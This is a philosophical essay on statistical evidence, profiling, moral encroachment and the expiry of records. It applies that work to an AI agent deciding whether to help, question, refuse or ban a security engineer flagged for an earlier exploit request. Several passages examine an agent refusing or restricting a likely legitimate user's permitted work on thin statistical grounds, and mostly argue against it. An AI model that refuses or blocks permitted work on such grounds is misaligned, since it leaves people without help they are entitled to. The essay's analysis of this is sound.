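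Enoch and colleagues therefore rest their case against statistical evidence in court on incentives. If John knows that the court will convict him because of what the rest of the crowd did, buying a ticket won't protect him, so he may as well climb the fence. An agent that refused the engineer's requests no matter what she did would also give her less reason to follow the rules. As Enoch and colleagues acknowledge, a personal record also leaves John with less to lose once he has one as a gatecrasher, but the prospect of a record gives him more reason not to gatecrash the first time.

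Di Bello and O'Neil (2020), in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, raise two objections to this account. First, evidence that a defendant fits a criminal profile is rarely enough to convict by itself, so people who fit one still have a strong incentive to obey the law. Second, weaker deterrence harms the public in general, so it doesn't explain why an innocent defendant in particular has a complaint. The first objection would also apply to an agent that treats a flag as one consideration among several, but not to one that refuses a request because of the flag alone.

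### The unequal risk to innocent people

Di Bello and O'Neil argue that the wrong lies in how the risk of error is distributed among innocent people. They begin with a 1992 case in which Minneapolis police arrested two brothers of Hmong ancestry after a package of opium arrived at their apartment. An expert witness testified that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who were 6% of the population. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited the jury to count the brothers' ancestry against them.

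According to Di Bello and O'Neil, innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants with comparably serious charges. If a state gave college graduates a jury of twelve and everyone else a jury of six, because guilty people without a degree were more likely to offend again if acquitted, the policy might prevent some crimes. But innocent people without a degree would have good reason to complain.

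Profile evidence creates the same inequality, since lawmakers can tell before any trial whom it could count against. An eyewitness, by contrast, could mistakenly identify anyone. Some people are more likely to be misidentified, such as Black suspects when the witness is white, but a jury that knows this can offset the greater risk by giving such testimony less weight. Giving profile evidence its correct weight doesn't remove the inequality, because it still counts only against people who fit the profile.

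The engineer could make a similar complaint. In the million-user example, the only harmless users who faced questions were those with flags, and the provider could predict that many of them would work in security. But Di Bello and O'Neil apply their right only to trials. They leave open whether extra police stops are unfair to innocent members of a profiled group, who may gain more in safety than they lose. A question from an agent is much more like a police stop than a conviction, so their argument is weakest against friction and stronger against severe restrictions. It also doesn't explain the gatecrasher case, as they point out, because anyone could end up in such a crowd.

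### Grounds that people can foresee and avoid

Renée Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that the right to be treated as an individual doesn't forbid statistical prediction. On her account, it requires that the procedures of criminal law be justifiable to each person subject to them, so that wrongdoing by some people doesn't become a reason to impose extra costs on others. A factor that authorities use to predict crime must meet three conditions:

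- **Control:** people can deliberately change or avoid it.
- **Transparency:** people can find out that it counts against them, and roughly how.
- **Burdens:** if it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, those same people must gain more from its use than they lose.

A hidden behavioral fingerprint fails the transparency condition, and secrecy also makes users' control over their behavior almost useless. The colleague could stop working at night, but he doesn't know he has a reason to. Jorgensen requires that law-abiding people have a real chance to avoid the factor, but the engineer could avoid exploit requests only by neglecting part of her job. Jorgensen is especially critical of systems that learn unexpected correlations from large datasets, because they can make harmless conduct count against people after the fact.

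A provider might object that attackers would change their habits if it published the fingerprint. Jorgensen answers that such gaming is a problem only when a factor is loosely connected to wrongdoing and easy to change. Someone who avoids buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, for example, also gives up a step toward making a bomb. A provider could similarly announce that requests to disable a victim's security logs will lead to extra checks, though it couldn't safely announce that it looks for a certain typing rhythm.

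Security teams would object that a trivial habit can identify intruders very well as long as the intruders don't know anyone is looking for it. Jorgensen doesn't refute this, but she argues that in criminal law the gain in efficiency rarely justifies the secrecy, given what the state can do to people. She accepts that secret factors may be permissible in many other administrative decisions, and she is more open to them for white-collar crime, where extra scrutiny is little more than a hassle for most suspects. By that reasoning, a hidden fingerprint might justify an identity check for the colleague, but it would be a poor basis for closing his account, because he had no way to avoid the suspicion and might never learn enough to contest it.

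### Whether a user's own past is different

The engineer's flag records something she did, but what it predicts about her depends on how other people with similar flags have behaved. The same is true of a criminal record. Di Bello and O'Neil cite an estimate that people with a burglary conviction are 125 times as likely to commit burglary as the general population, and that figure comes from burglars in general. Enoch and colleagues suggest that evidence of a person's character is a kind of "intrapersonal statistical evidence". It avoids the usual complaint that statistics aren't about the person being judged, but is open to the complaint that it isn't about the act in question.

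The best reply is that people choose their conduct but not their ancestry. The philosopher Antony Duff, whom Jorgensen quotes, holds that respect for autonomy forbids us to call anyone criminally dangerous until they have made themselves so by their own criminal conduct. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals requires us to give reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their lives, and to respect their capacity to make their own choices in the future. An agent that followed Eidelson could consider the engineer's exploit request, but it would also have to consider her eight ordinary work sessions and her question about her own company's network, and it couldn't treat her next choice as already made.

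The appeal to choice supports some uses of a record much better than others. If the engineer had broken into a competitor's server, she would have met Duff's condition. But she chose only to ask an ambiguous question, which is not a crime, and she had no reason to think it would count against her. Her colleague chose his working hours but not what other people with similar hours did.

Di Bello and O'Neil reject the appeal to choice even for most proven offenses. They argue that a past burglary shouldn't expose an innocent defendant to a greater risk of conviction after he has been punished for it. They admit they have no general argument against taking choices into account, and that doing so is more plausible for some choices, such as joining a criminal organization.

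American courts face the same question when a defendant has a criminal record. Under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors generally can't use earlier crimes to show that the defendant is the kind of person who would commit this one. They may use them to prove other things, such as motive, a plan or the defendant's identity. Defendants may offer evidence of their good character, though prosecutors can then rebut it. After a conviction, judges can usually consider the record when deciding the sentence.

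An agent that followed a similar rule couldn't refuse the engineer's request on the ground that she is the sort of person who attacks systems. But the exception for plans might well apply to her. The exploit and the version list concern the same library, and an attacker would want the exploit first and then a list of servers it works on. Someone about to install an update would want the same list. The two requests therefore probably belong to one project, but the record doesn't show whether that project is an attack or a repair.

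### A type of crime and this crime

In earlier work with O'Neil, Marcello Di Bello accepted that profile evidence makes guilt more probable but argued that using it was unfair. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence* (2026), Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi now deny that it supports a verdict at all. They argue that a profile can show that someone is more likely to commit a certain type of crime at some time, but not that they committed the crime they are on trial for.

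Their main example is a burglary. If prior offenders commit 80% of burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population, a prior conviction seems to multiply the odds that a suspect is guilty by about 80. Di Bello and colleagues object that the 80% describes burglaries in general. They imagine four equally common kinds, of which prior offenders commit 40%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The average is about 74%, but prior offenders commit only 40% of daytime burglaries in wealthy neighborhoods, so 40% is the correct figure if the burglary on trial is of that kind. Usually nobody knows the figure for the kind of crime on trial, so the court can't tell how strong the evidence is.

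This example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. If prior offenders commit 40% of such burglaries and are 1% of the population, a prior conviction still multiplies the odds of guilt by about 40. A conviction would be worthless as evidence only if prior offenders were no more likely than other people to commit that kind of burglary. The argument shows that the strength of profile evidence is often uncertain, which is a good reason to be cautious with it but not to ignore it.

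The distinction is useful for an agent because a flag may raise the probability that the engineer will someday misuse the agent, even if it gives no reason to suspect this request. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that profiles are less controversial in decisions about pretrial release partly because judges are then assessing the risk of any future offense. An agent's provider could likewise use a flag to decide which accounts to monitor, and still require evidence about the version list before the agent refuses to write it.

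Di Bello and colleagues also contrast taking a precaution with blaming someone. A person who becomes more alert on entering a high-crime area accuses nobody, but a robbery victim who restrains one of two bystanders because of his ethnicity treats him as the robber without any evidence connecting him to the robbery. An agent that asks the engineer what her script is for is taking a precaution, whereas one that tells her it won't help her attack servers is accusing her of trying to attack them.

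### If all evidence is statistical

Skeptics deny that individualized evidence is a special category. Schauer, who defends profiling, argues that an apparently individual assessment "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes." We trust the witness in the bus case because witnesses like her are usually right, and we believe the engineer's manager because written instructions are usually genuine.

Thomson was willing to grant that our confidence in any causal claim may ultimately rest on statistics, and she accepted that an eyewitness can be less reliable than a good statistic. But she claimed that individualized evidence also protects against being right by luck, which is valuable apart from any increase in probability. Her position is consistent, but a provider can't determine from it how many extra attacks to accept for the sake of that protection.

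Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition avoids the disputed category. Liu and Liang (2020) explain in *What it means to respect individuality* that, in his view, we treat someone as an individual if and only if our treatment is informed by all the relevant information reasonably available to us. That information includes group statistics and the engineer's record, so an agent that ignored her record would fail to treat her as an individual. But it would also fail if it relied on a one-line note about an exploit when it could have read the whole conversation, including her question about her company's network. Under this definition, fair treatment may require an agent to remember more about its users.

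Liu and Liang think that the definition is too demanding, because nobody considers every relevant fact, and that respect for individuality comes in degrees. How much more evidence we should look for depends on how difficult it is to get and how much our judgment will affect the person. They imagine a vaccine against a fast-spreading, deadly virus that causes severe discomfort in a few people who are naturally immune. If many people would die while doctors tested for immunity, the doctors may vaccinate without testing. If the vaccine would kill immune people, the reason to test first becomes much stronger. An agent can ask the engineer about her script in seconds, whereas a refusal could delay an urgent repair, so it should at least ask before it refuses.

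Liu and Liang also want individualized evidence to take priority when it conflicts with statistics about a group. In one of their examples, 90% of Buddhists in a certain population have a disease, but a test that is 90% reliable indicates that John, a Buddhist, doesn't have it. They say we would usually rely on the test when deciding whether to treat him. If the test is equally reliable for sick and healthy people, however, the probability that John is sick is 50%. A skeptic could fairly say that the doctor should run another test instead of favoring the first. Similarly, if the engineer's explanation left the agent in doubt, the agent could ask to see her manager's instructions.

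In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly doubts that failure to treat people as individuals can account for wrongful stereotyping, because on any interpretation it either doesn't reliably pick out the wrongful cases or doesn't adequately explain what is wrong with them. An agent could consider everything the engineer has ever typed, conclude that she is probably harmless, and still refuse her request to be on the safe side. She would have a complaint even though the agent had overlooked nothing about her.

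## Whether the risk of wronging someone raises the evidence required

Defenders of moral encroachment would let the agent consult the engineer's record. But they think the agent needs more evidence to conclude that she is an attacker than to conclude that she likes short answers, because mistaking her for an attacker would seriously wrong her. This thesis is more controversial than ordinary caution about acting on a conclusion, because it concerns whether the agent may draw the conclusion at all.

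### From practical stakes to moral stakes

The idea comes from an older debate about whether practical stakes affect what a person knows. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* retells the standard example. Hannah and her wife drive past their bank on a Friday and see long lines. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow and they can deposit their paychecks then. In a second version, they have a bill coming due and almost nothing in their account. When her wife points out that banks change their hours, Hannah says she doesn't know the bank will be open. Her evidence is the same in both versions. Philosophers who accept pragmatic encroachment think she is right both times, because a person needs more evidence to know something when being wrong would have worse consequences.

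Moral encroachment concerns the risk of wronging someone else. The best-known example happened to the historian John Hope Franklin in 1995, on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. He was hosting a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been the first Black member. The club still had few Black members, but nearly all its attendants were Black. As Franklin walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat.

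The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that the woman's assumption took full account of the probabilities and was perhaps even rational. She reached what she called "the sad conclusion" that in a society structured by race, it seems impossible to be both rational and fair. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* tries to avoid that conclusion. It mentions prior criminal convictions among the traits that raise the worry, so the worry isn't confined to race.

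One solution is moral encroachment, the view that the risk of wronging someone raises the evidence a belief requires. On this view, if a mistake would wrong Franklin, the woman needed better evidence than the makeup of the club's staff, and her belief was irrational as well as insulting. An agent that took the engineer for an attacker because of her flag would also be reasoning badly, even if it stayed polite.

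### Beliefs that wrong people

Rima Basu holds that people can wrong each other by what they believe, whether or not they act on it. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) introduces the idea with a prayer in which a congregation confesses to having sinned "in thought, word, and deed". Basu supports it with cases in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*. Mark, who has been sober for eight months, comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on his sleeve, and his partner concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks the partner owes Mark an apology for believing this, although the evidence pointed that way. In another case, a security guard believes that a customer has stolen a purse but does nothing because he hates his employer, and Basu thinks he has still wronged her.

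If Basu is right, a stored conclusion that the engineer is an attacker could wrong her even if no agent acted on it. But the argument relies on intuitions that many people don't share. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, apply it to COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanors, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. One of the two authors finds it very intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden. The other doesn't share that intuition if nobody saw the score or acted on it.

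Basu also objects to the way Sherlock Holmes treats people as objects to be "studied, predicted, and managed", even when he only guesses, correctly, what they ate for breakfast. A system that keeps a behavioral fingerprint treats users in much the same way, and so does any memory system that learns a user's habits in order to help. But it is hard to believe that an agent wrongs the engineer by predicting that she will want her scripts in Python.

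Someone who rejects Basu's claim can still accept moral encroachment. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the claim but distinguishes it from moral encroachment, which in its most plausible form concerns only how much evidence an attitude needs. One could therefore still defend encroachment by starting from the risk of harmful treatment.

### Treating a question as settled

Renée Jorgensen, whose conditions for fair prediction require that people can foresee and avoid what counts against them, gave such a defense in earlier work published under the name Bolinger. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* is about acceptance, which means taking a claim for granted. People who accept a claim stop considering that it might be false, pay less attention to evidence against it and act on it without further thought. Everyone has to do this constantly.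 For example, someone who plans to stop at the grocery store on the way home doesn't consider whether it has burned down.

According to Bolinger, evidence can justify acceptance in two ways. The first way is to make the chance of error so small, given the stakes, that certainty wouldn't change what is best to do, either now or in later decisions made before the person can expect to discover a mistake. The second way is to be strong in a way that statistics usually aren't, for instance by passing Enoch and colleagues' sensitivity test, as a good eyewitness's testimony does.

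If the woman at the Cosmos Club had been right about Franklin, she would only have gotten her coat slightly sooner. But one such mistake also does Franklin little harm, so that harm alone can't explain why she needed better evidence. Bolinger's explanation is that such mistakes add up. Race is visible and lasts a lifetime, so the same people face the same inference repeatedly, and together these mistakes deprive them of chances to be seen as having authority. Someone who knows that many others already rely on a stereotype has a stronger moral reason not to add to the harm.

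This version suits AI systems because it doesn't require deciding whether they have beliefs. An agent treats a question as settled if it stops checking and acts as though the answer were certain, and an observer can test for that. Ma and Valton similarly think their argument would be nearly as strong if AI systems had only "belief-like states".

An agent with memory may settle the question when it writes an entry. If the entry records the engineer's request as a wish to attack systems, every later session that retrieves it starts from that conclusion without the evidence for it.

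### Opinions about probability

Bolinger's argument does not extend to credences, or degrees of confidence. A guest can be fairly confident that a man is on the staff and still look for a name badge. Bolinger therefore thinks people may raise their credence in line with statistics, as long as they have good reason to think the statistics are relevant to the person.

This exemption matters for an agent that acts on a risk score. The agent may treat the engineer according to her estimated 8.3% chance of being dangerous, from the example of a million users, without ever concluding that she is an attacker. If moral stakes raise the evidence required only for full belief or acceptance, they do not raise it for the risk score.

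Sarah Moss holds that the risk of wronging someone does not raise the evidence required. Marley (2023), in *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, explains her view with a police officer who sees a young Black man in a mostly white neighborhood after a crime. Based on some crime statistics, the officer judges that he is more likely than other young people in the area to be guilty of something. Although she hasn't concluded that he is guilty, Moss considers her opinion morally risky because it would harm him if it were false. Moss therefore holds that the officer should consider whether he differs from the average member of his group. The statistics can't rule that out, so the officer may be justified in her high confidence that he is likely to be guilty, but she doesn't *know* that he is.

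Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* says people have a right to be judged on their own merits, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously even when a statistic makes it improbable. For the engineer, the possibility is that 8.3% is the wrong figure for her. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,890 flagged users work in security and only 50 of those 5,000 are dangerous. Her chance of being dangerous is then 1%, too low to justify even a question. An agent that hasn't considered this doesn't know how likely she is to be dangerous, even if 8.3% is exactly right for flagged users as a whole.

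Marley thinks Moss's standard is too demanding. In one example, a toy designer named Susan has run hundreds of tests on a toy that contains traces of a toxic chemical. Marley argues that Moss must say Susan still doesn't know the toy is safe, because a mistake could hurt children, even though the same tests could tell her how much of the chemical is in a wooden deck. A defender of Moss could answer that repeated tests of the toy itself do rule out the worrying possibilities, whereas a statistic about flagged users doesn't show whether the engineer is an exception. That seems right about Susan, but it doesn't give a provider a clear rule for which possibilities its agent has to rule out.

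It is also unclear what harm a false score does to someone who never learns of it. Moss mentions that people may have to confront stereotypes that don't fit them, and may come to act as others expect. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* objects that such harms can't be common, because people often don't notice that someone is profiling them. The engineer may well not notice, but she would still wait longer for her script, so she would still bear the burden of lost opportunities that Bolinger describes.

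Ma and Valton suggest a more practical way to apply moral encroachment to scores. Suppose an algorithm gives one patient a 75% chance of having terminal cancer and another a 75% chance of having the flu. They propose that the cancer figure should be based on more tests, or more reliable ones, than the flu figure. A provider could similarly let its agent ask a question based on a score drawn from 20 past cases, but require thousands of cases before a score could limit anyone's account.

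### Two thresholds for the engineer

The decision rule compares the harm a restriction would prevent with the burden it would place on harmless users. Bolinger's test depends instead on whether the agent would act differently if it were certain the engineer was an attacker.

In the earlier example, a question cost a harmless user 1 unit and averted 50 units of harm if the user was dangerous, while a refusal cost 20 and averted 100. Suppose the agent could also close her account, which would cost a harmless user 1,000 units and avert 200. The best response then depends on the probability that she is dangerous:

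| Probability that she is dangerous | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Write the script |
| 2% to 27.5% | Ask what it is for |
| 27.5% to 90.7% | Refuse the request |
| Above 90.7% | Close the account |

Because the agent can ask a question, refusing now requires a 27.5% probability that the user is an attacker, instead of 16.7%. At 8.3%, asking is the best response. If the agent were certain she was an attacker, the best response would be to close her account. Its doubt therefore changes which response is best, so it may not treat her as an attacker. On the statistics alone, it could do so only above 90.7%, while the threshold for asking is about 2%. Between these thresholds, the agent might be right to refuse a particular request, but it would have to leave open whether she is an attacker.

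One of Bolinger's cases supports requiring little evidence before asking a question. A guest at the Cosmos Club wants a drink and sees a man who looks like an attendant. All attendants wear nameplates, so the guest can walk over and check for one before saying anything. The guest may assume that the man is an attendant, since a mistake would lead only to a wasted walk. A question to the engineer can work the same way if it is neutral and the agent is ready to accept a good answer.

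These thresholds draw largely on the same stakes and probabilities as the decision rule, but Bolinger's account of moral encroachment does add to it. The decision rule assesses one restriction at a time. An agent that has concluded the engineer is dangerous will also discount her explanations and may be wary of her next ten requests, so the harm of a mistake includes all of that. Bolinger's account also considers the kind of evidence, while the rule considers only how probable the danger is. A message in which the engineer named a company she intended to break into could justify a conclusion that a statistic of equal strength could not.

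Moral encroachment is a poor reason to change the score. Suppose a system lowered the engineer's score from 8.3% to 4% because suspicion would hurt her, and then applied the decision rule. It would count the same harm twice, once in the score and again when the rule weighed the harm of a mistake. The provider would also underestimate how many users were dangerous.

### Whether better use of evidence is enough

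Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, argues that the woman at the Cosmos Club used her evidence badly. The attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. He was about eighty, which would be very old for an attendant, and he was entertaining guests. The woman relied on his race when his clothes were a much better guide. More generally, a statistic supports only a conclusion about what is likely. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we can conclude that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. This explanation relies only on the ordinary rule that beliefs should fit the evidence.

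Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment has strange results. Most people have brown eyes, so we may believe that a randomly chosen person probably does. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, so the same belief about a random prisoner is even better supported. Yet being a prisoner is a morally sensitive trait, so moral encroachment seems to require more evidence for the better-supported belief. Bolinger could reply that her view doesn't have this result, because a mistake about a prisoner's eye color wrongs nobody.

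Basu (2021) acknowledges that defenders have to show that moral considerations are necessary for justifying at least some beliefs. They need a case where someone has used all the available evidence well and still shouldn't draw the conclusion. Gardiner doubts that the usual examples are such cases, because in real life people can also see someone's clothes, manner and behavior. An AI agent often can't see these and may have only a one-line note and a one-line request, so the sparse evidence that Gardiner finds unrealistic could be routine for an agent.

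Even so, the two sides would give the agent much the same advice. The chance that the engineer is an attacker is only 8.3%, so Gardiner doesn't need morality to explain why the agent shouldn't conclude that she is one. If a better monitor raised that chance to 95%, Gardiner would still allow only the conclusion that she probably is. Gardiner is also sympathetic to the idea that people shouldn't form a belief on weak evidence when better evidence is easy to get, but admits that the strictest evidentialists can't accept it. The agent can easily get better evidence by rereading the original conversation or asking the engineer.

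Gardiner would let the agent adopt a working hypothesis about the engineer, provided it gives the hypothesis up easily. While Gardiner was writing the essay in a coffee shop, two young men asked how the homework was going. Most people who sit in cafes with books and notes probably are doing homework, and Gardiner didn't feel wronged by the guess. The men treated Gardiner poorly afterward, when they heard that it was a book chapter and kept doubting it, even asking for the book's title. An agent that asked the engineer about her script and then ignored a good answer would treat her the same way.

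### Whether moral reasons can bear on belief

If someone offered Hannah money to believe that the bank was open, she would have a reason to want the belief but no more evidence for it. Critics say that moral reasons, like the money, are the wrong kind of reason for belief. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) pairs this problem with one that arises when defenders try to avoid it. They could say that a belief is morally acceptable whenever it is rational, but then morality would add no requirement beyond rationality.

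Bolinger's account avoids both problems. She excludes bribes and threats because they aren't harms that result from relying on a false belief. Moral stakes help determine how good the evidence must be, but only evidence can meet that standard. So the harm a mistake would do to the engineer isn't evidence that she is innocent, but it affects when the agent may stop looking for evidence. This answer works best for acceptance, which is partly a practical attitude. Whether it also works for belief in the strict sense matters less for an agent, because the agent affects the user through what it treats as settled.

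*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* points out that failing to believe someone can also wrong them. James, a Black American, goes to an emergency room with shoulder pain, his fourth visit in a month. The doctor finds nothing wrong, doesn't believe him and sends him home without pain medication. Studies have found that Black patients are more likely to have their pain ignored or undertreated. The paper argues that because disbelieving James risks wronging him, the doctor needs less evidence to believe him.

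If moral stakes can lower the evidence required as well as raise it, a defender of the engineer can't count only the harm to her. The people who depend on the attacked servers suffer if the agent fails to recognize a real attacker. Bolinger allows that a serious risk in not accepting a claim can justify accepting it on weaker evidence. Here that risk is modest, because an attacker could easily get the version list elsewhere. James's case also matters after the agent asks its question. Disbelieving an honest explanation is a mistake too, and it can wrong the engineer even if the question was reasonable.

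### Suspending judgment

Ross, in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality*, proposes an alternative that keeps the ordinary standards for belief. In Ross's example, an interviewer vaguely remembers that a job candidate was involved in a disreputable affair with a friend. An old email would settle it, but knowing would make the interviewer unfairly hostile, so the interviewer decides to leave the question open until after the interview. On Ross's view, morality governs that decision, but only the evidence would determine whether any belief the interviewer formed was justified.

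Ross recommends suspending judgment by default when the only evidence about a person's virtues, vices or intelligence is a statistic about their demographic group. Suppose one group commits 90% of the teaspoon thefts at a diner, and some spoons go missing. Ross thinks the waiter should suspend judgment even on whether customers from that group are more likely than others to have taken them.

Ross thinks this policy covers cases that moral encroachment misses. Someone who forms prejudiced beliefs about people in a magazine isn't going to act on them, so it is hard to say what risk should raise the evidence required. Assuming that an Asian stranger is good at math may not harm the stranger either. Ross objects to both because they conflict with social equality, which requires that people start out equal in earning others' esteem. By the same reasoning, an agent that trusted some users more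 because of their demographic group would be flawed, even if it never distrusted anyone.

An agent could suspend judgment by leaving the exploit entry unread when someone asks for a version list, just as the interviewer doesn't open the email. But then it couldn't limit its questions to flagged users, which is the main advantage of keeping a record.

Ross's own examples suggest that the policy needn't go that far. In one, 19 of the 20 employees on the deck of a cruise ship rob and torture a passenger, and nobody can tell which one was innocent. One of the 20 later moves in next door to you. Ross thinks you may decide not to leave a spare key with this neighbor, but probably shouldn't publicly denounce them as dangerous. Neither having been on that ship nor having once asked for an exploit is a lasting, visible trait for which people face oppression. The engineer is owed more benefit of the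 doubt than the neighbor, because she has only an 8.3% chance of being dangerous, while the neighbor has a 95% chance of being guilty. Ross's reasoning would still seem to permit mild caution toward her.

### Users who once asked about exploits

Philosophers developed these views mainly to explain what is wrong with profiling by race and sex. Users who once asked about exploits are a very different class because they share no history of subordination. Basu thinks such a history is part of what made the mistake about Franklin so serious. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes a hypothetical club whose owner has a personal preference for hiring red-haired staff. A member who mistakes a red-haired guest for an employee seems to do nothing wrong, even if the guest was as likely to be an employee as Franklin was at the Cosmos Club.

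Marley makes a similar distinction for a different reason. A shopkeeper who suspects a Black customer of theft because of crime statistics seems to reason worse than a student who suspects a fraternity member of an assault because of statistics about fraternities. Marley argues that this is because statistics about marginalized groups are more likely to come from biased practices, which makes them worse evidence. On both accounts, the engineer is more like the red-haired guest or the fraternity member than like Franklin.

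But Bolinger also applies her argument about repeated errors to the Blue Bus Company, which has no history of being oppressed, so the argument doesn't depend on subordination. If courts treated the company's market share as proof, they would hold it liable for every bus accident in the area for which there was no better evidence. This policy is unfair to Blue Bus because the company would bear the same error over and over, whereas an eyewitness's mistakes wouldn't all fall on one company.

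One person's odd prejudice usually does limited harm because few others share it. If one guard distrusts anyone who works at night, the next guard probably doesn't. But when many companies use the same model, an equally odd correlation can act much like a common stereotype. Suppose three services each wrongly flag 1% of the same million harmless users. If their errors are independent, all three will flag only about one person. If they use the same model and see the same conduct, all three will flag the same 10,000 people. Both cases produce 30,000 wrong flags, but in the second, the people flagged can't escape by switching between the services.

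The engineer also hasn't given up her right to complain by asking for the exploit. Bolinger imagines a variation on the Franklin case in which Franklin comes to a Halloween party in a staff uniform. A woman who takes him for staff doesn't wrong him, because everyone knows what a uniform means and he could easily have worn something else. An exploit request has no such agreed meaning, and the engineer's job requires her to make such requests.

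The case for extending these views therefore depends on how widely the error spreads. If a single assistant keeps the note and no other system makes the same inference, the engineer can use a different assistant, and her situation is much like the red-haired guest's. If the same model handles her requests at work, at her hosting company and at her bank, a mistake about her does far more harm. Doubling the harm assigned to a wrongly closed account in the earlier example, from 1,000 units to 2,000, raises the threshold for treating her as an attacker from 90.7% to 95.2%. The threshold for asking her a single neutral question stays at 2%, unless she has to answer it everywhere she goes.

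Some behavioral fingerprints resemble the original cases much more than the exploit flag does. Working hours can reveal which part of the world a person lives in, and an unusual typing rhythm can result from a disability. A system that distrusts people for such patterns may in effect be profiling them by nationality or disability, even if it has no record of either.

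## The case for letting a user's record expire

Suppose the engineer's flag is five years old and she has done nothing suspicious since. If the agent gives the flag as much weight as it did at first, she still has to explain herself whenever her work touches a vulnerability. People who would let the record expire object to this even if the original suspicion was reasonable. They make moral arguments about what people owe each other and economic arguments about how people behave when they know a record will expire. Most of the economic evidence comes from credit markets, because many countries make credit bureaus delete old defaults.

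### Leaving the past behind

Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, builds on her view that beliefs can wrong people and argues that memories can too. She draws on Hilde Lindemann's view that a person's identity consists partly of the stories others tell about them. Treating someone well therefore includes letting go of stories that no longer fit. Basu says her parents would wrong her if they still saw her through the stories they had constructed before she came out.

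Early American juvenile courts destroyed young offenders' records for a similar reason. The Arizona Supreme Court wrote in 1965 that the law's policy was to bury youthful errors in "the graveyard of the forgotten past." A panic about crime weakened that protection in the 1980s and 1990s. Basu blames the panic largely on a racist myth about young Black "superpredators." Today, several agencies may hold copies of the same juvenile record. A school that sees one may suspend the student, which creates a new record that is harder to erase.

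Basu thinks other considerations can override the duty to forget. The public may need to know about official misconduct, and some crimes should perhaps stay on record even if a child committed them. In a note, she also supports forgetting on grounds of accuracy, because old evidence is a poorer guide to who a person is now, and someone who holds on to it is more likely to misjudge that person.

Her argument best suits people who have changed. If the engineer had broken into a competitor's server at 19 and then spent ten years defending networks, an agent that still treated her as an intruder would be relying on an outdated record. But the actual engineer was never an attacker. She needs the record corrected, and expiry helps her only by limiting how long the mistake lasts.

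The most specific duty Basu defends is to forget what we learn through a violation of someone's privacy, unless something weightier is at stake. This duty also doesn't fully cover the engineer's case, because she typed her request to the agent herself and the agent didn't violate her privacy by receiving it. The duty would be easier to apply if the provider passed her flag to her bank.

### Deleting, archiving and siloing

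Basu distinguishes three kinds of forgetting, and each has a counterpart in software. No-trace forgetting erases the information. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Clementine has a company remove her memories of a former boyfriend, but the company keeps a recording, which later arrives in her mail. Deletion in an AI system can fail in the same way if a provider deletes the entry about the exploit but leaves a profile line, "interested in attacking systems", that a background process wrote from it. The engineer would then be worse off, because the conclusion would remain without the evidence that might have cleared her.

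In archival forgetting, the information still exists but is hard to reach, like an email on the 137th page of an inbox. Basu's public example is Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose old foreclosure notices appeared first when anyone searched for his name. A European court ruled in 2014 that the notices could stay online but that Google had to remove its links to them. A provider could similarly move the engineer's entry to storage that only a human investigator can open. The agent would then treat her as a stranger, and the evidence would still be there if someone later attacked her company.

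Siloing makes information available for one purpose but not for others. Your doctor should think about your rash at the clinic but not mention it in the supermarket. An agent could consult the engineer's flag when she asks for attack code but not when she asks for a birthday poem. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a version of this for AI memory in general, in which systems isolate sensitive entries by user, task and level of privilege.

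Critics of a duty to forget point out that people can't forget at will. Basu answers that we have some indirect control, for instance by not dwelling on a memory. Software makes this much easier, since the retrieval step can skip an entry. But the entry must not reach the language model at all, because it can still affect the reply even if the model is told to ignore it.

Studies of credit records help show who should have access to a person's record. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* examined what happened when bankruptcy flags disappeared from Americans' credit reports. Their credit limits rose substantially, but their employment and earnings did not change. The likely reason is that a hidden bankruptcy flag strongly predicted trouble with credit but did not predict how people fared in the labor market. Judged by what the flag predicts, lenders have a reason to see it and employers don't.

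Bos and Liberman's *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* found that people in Sweden were more likely to have a job, and earned more, when information about their past defaults disappeared earlier. The two studies disagree about whether credit records make it harder for people to find work, perhaps because they cover different countries and different kinds of record. Both give a reason to keep credit records away from employers, either because the records are useless for hiring or because they do harm there. However, Bos and Liberman add that this harm may also encourage people to repay their loans.

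### How an end date changes behavior

In 2007, over 90% of countries with credit bureaus had rules that erase old defaults, according to the economists Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi, cited in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019). Musto (2004) points out in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* that these rules affect behavior in opposite ways. People in financial trouble have more reason to file for bankruptcy if they know that the record will eventually disappear. But people who have already filed have more reason to use credit carefully, because a good history will be worth more once the bankruptcy is off their record.

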